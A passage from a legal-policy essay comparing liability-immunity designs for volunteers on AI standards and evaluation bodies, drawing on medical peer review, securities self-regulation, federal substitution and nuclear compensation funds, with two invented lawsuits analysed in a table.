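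The Act leaves the standards body liable, but it does not mention a member's commercial employer. Courts generally hold an employer liable even if the employee is personally immune, but B's employer would argue that it can't be liable for conduct that the Act excuses. The amendment should state that the employer's liability is unchanged.

C would remain outside the Act because the nonprofit pays C's stipend. Congress has not raised the $500 limit since 1997, and adjusting it for inflation would only roughly double it.

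### Immunity in return for fair procedure

Hospitals use panels of doctors to decide whether a colleague is competent to practise there, a process called peer review. In the early 1970s Timothy Patrick, a surgeon in Astoria, Oregon, turned down a partnership in the clinic where he worked and set up a competing practice. In 1981 doctors from the clinic took part in proceedings to remove him from the staff of the town's only hospital. He sued them under antitrust law, and a jury awarded him $650,000, which the judge tripled.

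The verdict alarmed hospitals, and Congress passed the Health Care Quality Improvement Act in 1986. It protects the review body, its members and the people who assist them from damages if the panel:

- reasonably believed that its action would improve care;
- made a reasonable effort to find out the facts;
- gave the doctor notice and a fair hearing;
- reasonably believed that those facts justified the action.

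Courts presume that a panel met these conditions unless the doctor proves otherwise. Unlike the Volunteer Protection Act, this law clearly covers private federal antitrust claims, although governments can still sue. A panel that wins can recover its legal fees if the claim was frivolous or brought in bad faith. The doctor bears the loss, because the hospital's review body has the same immunity as the panel members.

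The conditions are easier to satisfy than they look. In 2000, Lawrence Poliner, a Dallas cardiologist, sued his reviewers over a suspension, and a jury awarded him more than $360 million. A federal appeals court threw out the whole award in 2008, but only after about eight years of litigation. It held that the reviewers' motives did not matter if their belief was objectively reasonable.

The Voluntary Consensus Standards Act of 2005 would have offered standards bodies a similar bargain. *Statutory Protection of SDO Volunteers* (Magid, 2005), a lawyer's slides for an American National Standards Institute (ANSI) conference, outlines the proposal. A standards body would not be liable for injuries attributed to a standard if it had followed either ANSI's accredited process or the federal government's definition of a consensus process. A claimant could overcome this protection only by showing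 that the body "knowingly and willingly engaged in intentional, bad faith or criminal misconduct". The proposal does not appear to have become law. Although the talk was about volunteers, the slide on the proposal mentions protection only for the standards body.

Fair procedure is a sensible condition for protection if the person harmed by the decision took part in the procedure. A doctor at a hearing can point out a mistake, and so can an AI developer who sees its test results before publication. Someone who breaks their neck in a swimming pool had no part in the committee's process, however open it was. According to Heidt, the pool institute followed an ANSI procedure in writing its standards, so the 2005 proposal might well have eliminated Shawn Meneely's $6.6 million judgment. The medical model therefore suits panels that judge a named product much better than committees that write safety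 standards.

### Government in the volunteer's place

Congress already makes the United States the defendant in place of some volunteers, including members of two election boards under 52 U.S.C. 20946. Since 1996 it has also allowed this for health professionals who volunteer at free clinics. The clinic applies to the federal health department and sponsors each volunteer, and a patient with a malpractice claim then sues the government.

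An AI version could work the same way as the free-clinic program. An agency would approve an evaluation body, and the body would name its test authors and panel members. Taxpayers would pay for the lawyers and any successful claim. But a developer complaining about a false verdict might recover nothing, because the Federal Tort Claims Act bars libel and similar claims. Free-clinic patients rarely have that problem, since their claims are for physical injury.

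This approach gives volunteers the most dependable legal representation, but the body would lose some of its independence. The agency that approves the body could also withdraw its approval, perhaps after a report on an AI model that the government uses.

### Absolute immunity for regulatory work

Stock exchanges and FINRA (formerly NASD), the private association that disciplines American stockbrokers, enforce federal securities law against their own members. Federal courts have given these "self-regulators" absolute immunity for this work, so a claim for damages fails even if it alleges bad faith. In Austin Municipal Securities v. NASD (1985), the Fifth Circuit extended the immunity to members of a disciplinary committee, who came from the securities industry. In DL Capital v. Nasdaq (2005), another appeals court refused to make an exception for fraud.

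The immunity covers only regulatory functions. In Weissman v. NASD (2007), an investor sued over advertisements that he said had promoted WorldCom's stock before the company collapsed. The Eleventh Circuit let his claim proceed because advertising was a private business activity.

The courts accepted such strong immunity because other controls exist. The federal Securities and Exchange Commission approves the self-regulators' rules and can overturn their disciplinary decisions. A broker disciplined by a biased committee can therefore appeal, but cannot sue for damages. No AI evaluation body has a supervisor like this. The auditors that California will recognise under SB 813 come closest, but the final act does not give them power to discipline anyone. An AI evaluator that wants the exchanges' immunity should first have to accept a regulator that can reverse its verdicts.

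### A fund paid for by industry or the public

A compensation fund can protect both the volunteer and the claimant, whereas immunity protects the volunteer at the claimant's expense. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set up a similar system for nuclear accidents in the United States. Reactor operators buy insurance that also covers others who might be liable, such as suppliers, and all the operators contribute if the damages from an accident exceed that coverage. The injured person is compensated up to a limit, and the supplier doesn't pay.

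Suppose ten AI developers each had to pay $200,000 a year into a similar fund for approved standards and evaluation bodies. In the hypothetical lawsuit, legal fees were $600,000 for the three volunteers and $400,000 for the nonprofit. One year's contributions would cover those fees and leave $1 million towards the developer's $2 million claim. The legal fees from two such cases in a year would use up the money, so the fund would need reserves or its own insurance.

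The levy would have to be compulsory, because a developer that could stop contributing after a bad test result would have leverage over everyone the fund protects. Developers also shouldn't decide whether a volunteer acted in good faith, since one of them may be the claimant. Public money avoids this problem. The British government's promise to its scientific advisers shows that a state can offer an indemnity by policy, without a statute. Any large fund might also attract lawsuits that nobody would have brought against a charity with $240,000.

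### Proposals made in 2025 and 2026

No one appears to have proposed a statute in 2025 or 2026 to protect people who volunteer on AI standards or evaluation bodies. The safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 would protect independent testers, but it relies on promises by developers.

The proposals that did appear would have protected AI developers. The first version of SB 813 included a "certification shield" that, according to the law firm Pillsbury, would have covered claims for personal injury or property damage but not intentional misconduct. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in Congress in June 2025, would have protected developers from some lawsuits over errors by professionals using their products, if the developers published specified information about their models.

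Such a shield could expose evaluators to more lawsuits. If a certificate stops an injured patient from suing the developer, the patient's lawyer will look for another defendant, and the people who granted the certificate are the obvious choice. A legislature that protects certified developers should therefore decide at the same time who will pay injured people and whether certifiers' volunteers can be held liable.

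### Objections to more immunity, and the replies

Andrew Popper, a law professor and the only opponent to testify at the 1997 House hearing, saw the Volunteer Protection Act as a transfer from injured people to the people who injure them. His objection is strongest when the organisation is insolvent and the volunteer is the only defendant with any money. Horwitz and Mead cite some evidence that after the state laws passed, nonprofits reorganised to keep their assets separate from their risky activities.

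Keeping the organisation liable answers part of this objection, but only if the organisation can pay. An AI statute could therefore make protection conditional on the organisation having insurance, as the Volunteer Protection Act already lets states do. So that volunteers don't lose immunity when the organisation misses a premium, the statute could require proof of insurance when an agency approves the organisation, and protect volunteers until the agency announces that the approval has ended. Porter once proposed a different safeguard, withholding immunity from volunteers whose organisations could not be sued.

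Immune volunteers may also take less care, though there is little evidence either way. The 2009 study counted volunteers, not accidents, so it can't show whether the laws made anyone careless. A test author has other reasons to be careful, such as a professional reputation. An organisation that stays liable has a strong reason to check the author's code, and can do so more easily than a judge can after the event. If the protection doesn't cover gross negligence, the individual also still has some legal reason to take care.

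Immunity is harder to justify for volunteers sent by companies. A company that sends an engineer to a committee may benefit from the resulting standard, and immunity for the engineer would make it cheaper for the company to influence the outcome. Keeping the employer liable would remove that financial advantage, but it wouldn't stop the engineer from pushing the employer's product. To address that, a statute needs to require volunteers to disclose their interests and penalize those who hide them.

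Supporters of immunity can also argue that it is unfair to sue someone for unpaid help. Waisman's *Negligence, Responsibility, and the Clumsy Samaritan* explores this kind of argument for people who help strangers in an emergency. All fifty states have emergency immunity, although critics say it has not encouraged more people to help. The fairness argument is weaker for committee members because they usually have weeks to ask for an indemnity before joining, while a passer-by at a car crash has no time to negotiate one.

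*Removing Torts* (2025) proposes that lawmakers considering immunity for an industry examine how likely successful lawsuits are and how immunity would affect accountability, deterrence and compensation. It also proposes that they keep any immunity they still think necessary as narrow as possible. Broad immunity for AI volunteers would probably not be justified under this approach today, because successful claims against individual volunteers are rare and the proven burden is legal fees.

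That points to a more modest reform than any of the five. Congress could let volunteers who win under the Volunteer Protection Act recover their legal fees from the claimant, as California does for defendants who win an anti-SLAPP motion. This would cost taxpayers nothing and not affect valid claims. Volunteers would still face legal bills in the first month, but a lawyer is more likely to wait for payment if the claimant may have to pay.

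### Two lawsuits under the five designs

The lawsuit against A, B and C is mostly about carelessness, so it is a fairly easy case for protection. A second invented case involves dishonesty.

D, an academic, sits unpaid on a standards committee that publishes its drafts, answers comments and hears appeals. D owns $400,000 of shares in a start-up that sells software for recording what AI agents do. The committee's rules require members to disclose such holdings, but D does not. D drafts a clause requiring a feature that only the start-up's software has, and the committee adopts it. A rival loses $3 million in orders and sues the standards body, D and the committee's chair, who knew nothing about the shares.

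The table assumes that each design copies its precedent closely, and that nobody in the first case acted dishonestly.

| Design | The failed model: A, B and C | The hidden shares: D and the chair |
|---|---|---|
| Wider Volunteer Protection Act | Protects A and B from the negligence claim, but not C. The nonprofit may still have to pay the developer. | Protects the chair from a negligence claim. D loses protection for willful misconduct. The body may still have to pay the rival. |
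| Immunity for fair procedure | Probably protects nobody, because the developer had no hearing. | Protects the body and the chair, and possibly D. The rival may recover nothing. |
| Government as defendant | Covers all three, but only if an agency had approved the nonprofit. The developer probably recovers nothing. | Covers the chair. D acted for private gain and is personally liable. |
| Absolute immunity | Protects all three and the nonprofit, but only if they were doing a regulator's work. The developer can appeal to the regulator. | Protects everyone, including D. |
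| Industry or public fund | Pays the lawyers and, up to its limit, the developer. | Pays the chair's lawyer. Pays D's lawyer too, but can reclaim the money if a court finds dishonesty. |

Immunity for fair procedure produces odder results. It might protect D, who cheated, because the committee as a whole followed its rules and had plausible reasons for the clause. The rival's appeal within the committee couldn't reveal the cheating, since nobody else knew about the shares. Yet A remains exposed to liability for an honest mistake. That result is less harsh than it seems, because a nonprofit that wanted the immunity would have shown the developer its results before publishing, and the developer would probably have spotted the scoring error.

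A drafter can fix the first result by removing protection from anyone who knowingly hid an interest that the body's rules required them to disclose. Without the word "knowingly", a member who forgot about a few shares in a pension fund could lose all protection, and a claimant's lawyer would search every disclosure form for a mistake. The exclusion should also apply only to the person who hid the interest, so that the chair still has a lawyer despite D's dishonesty.
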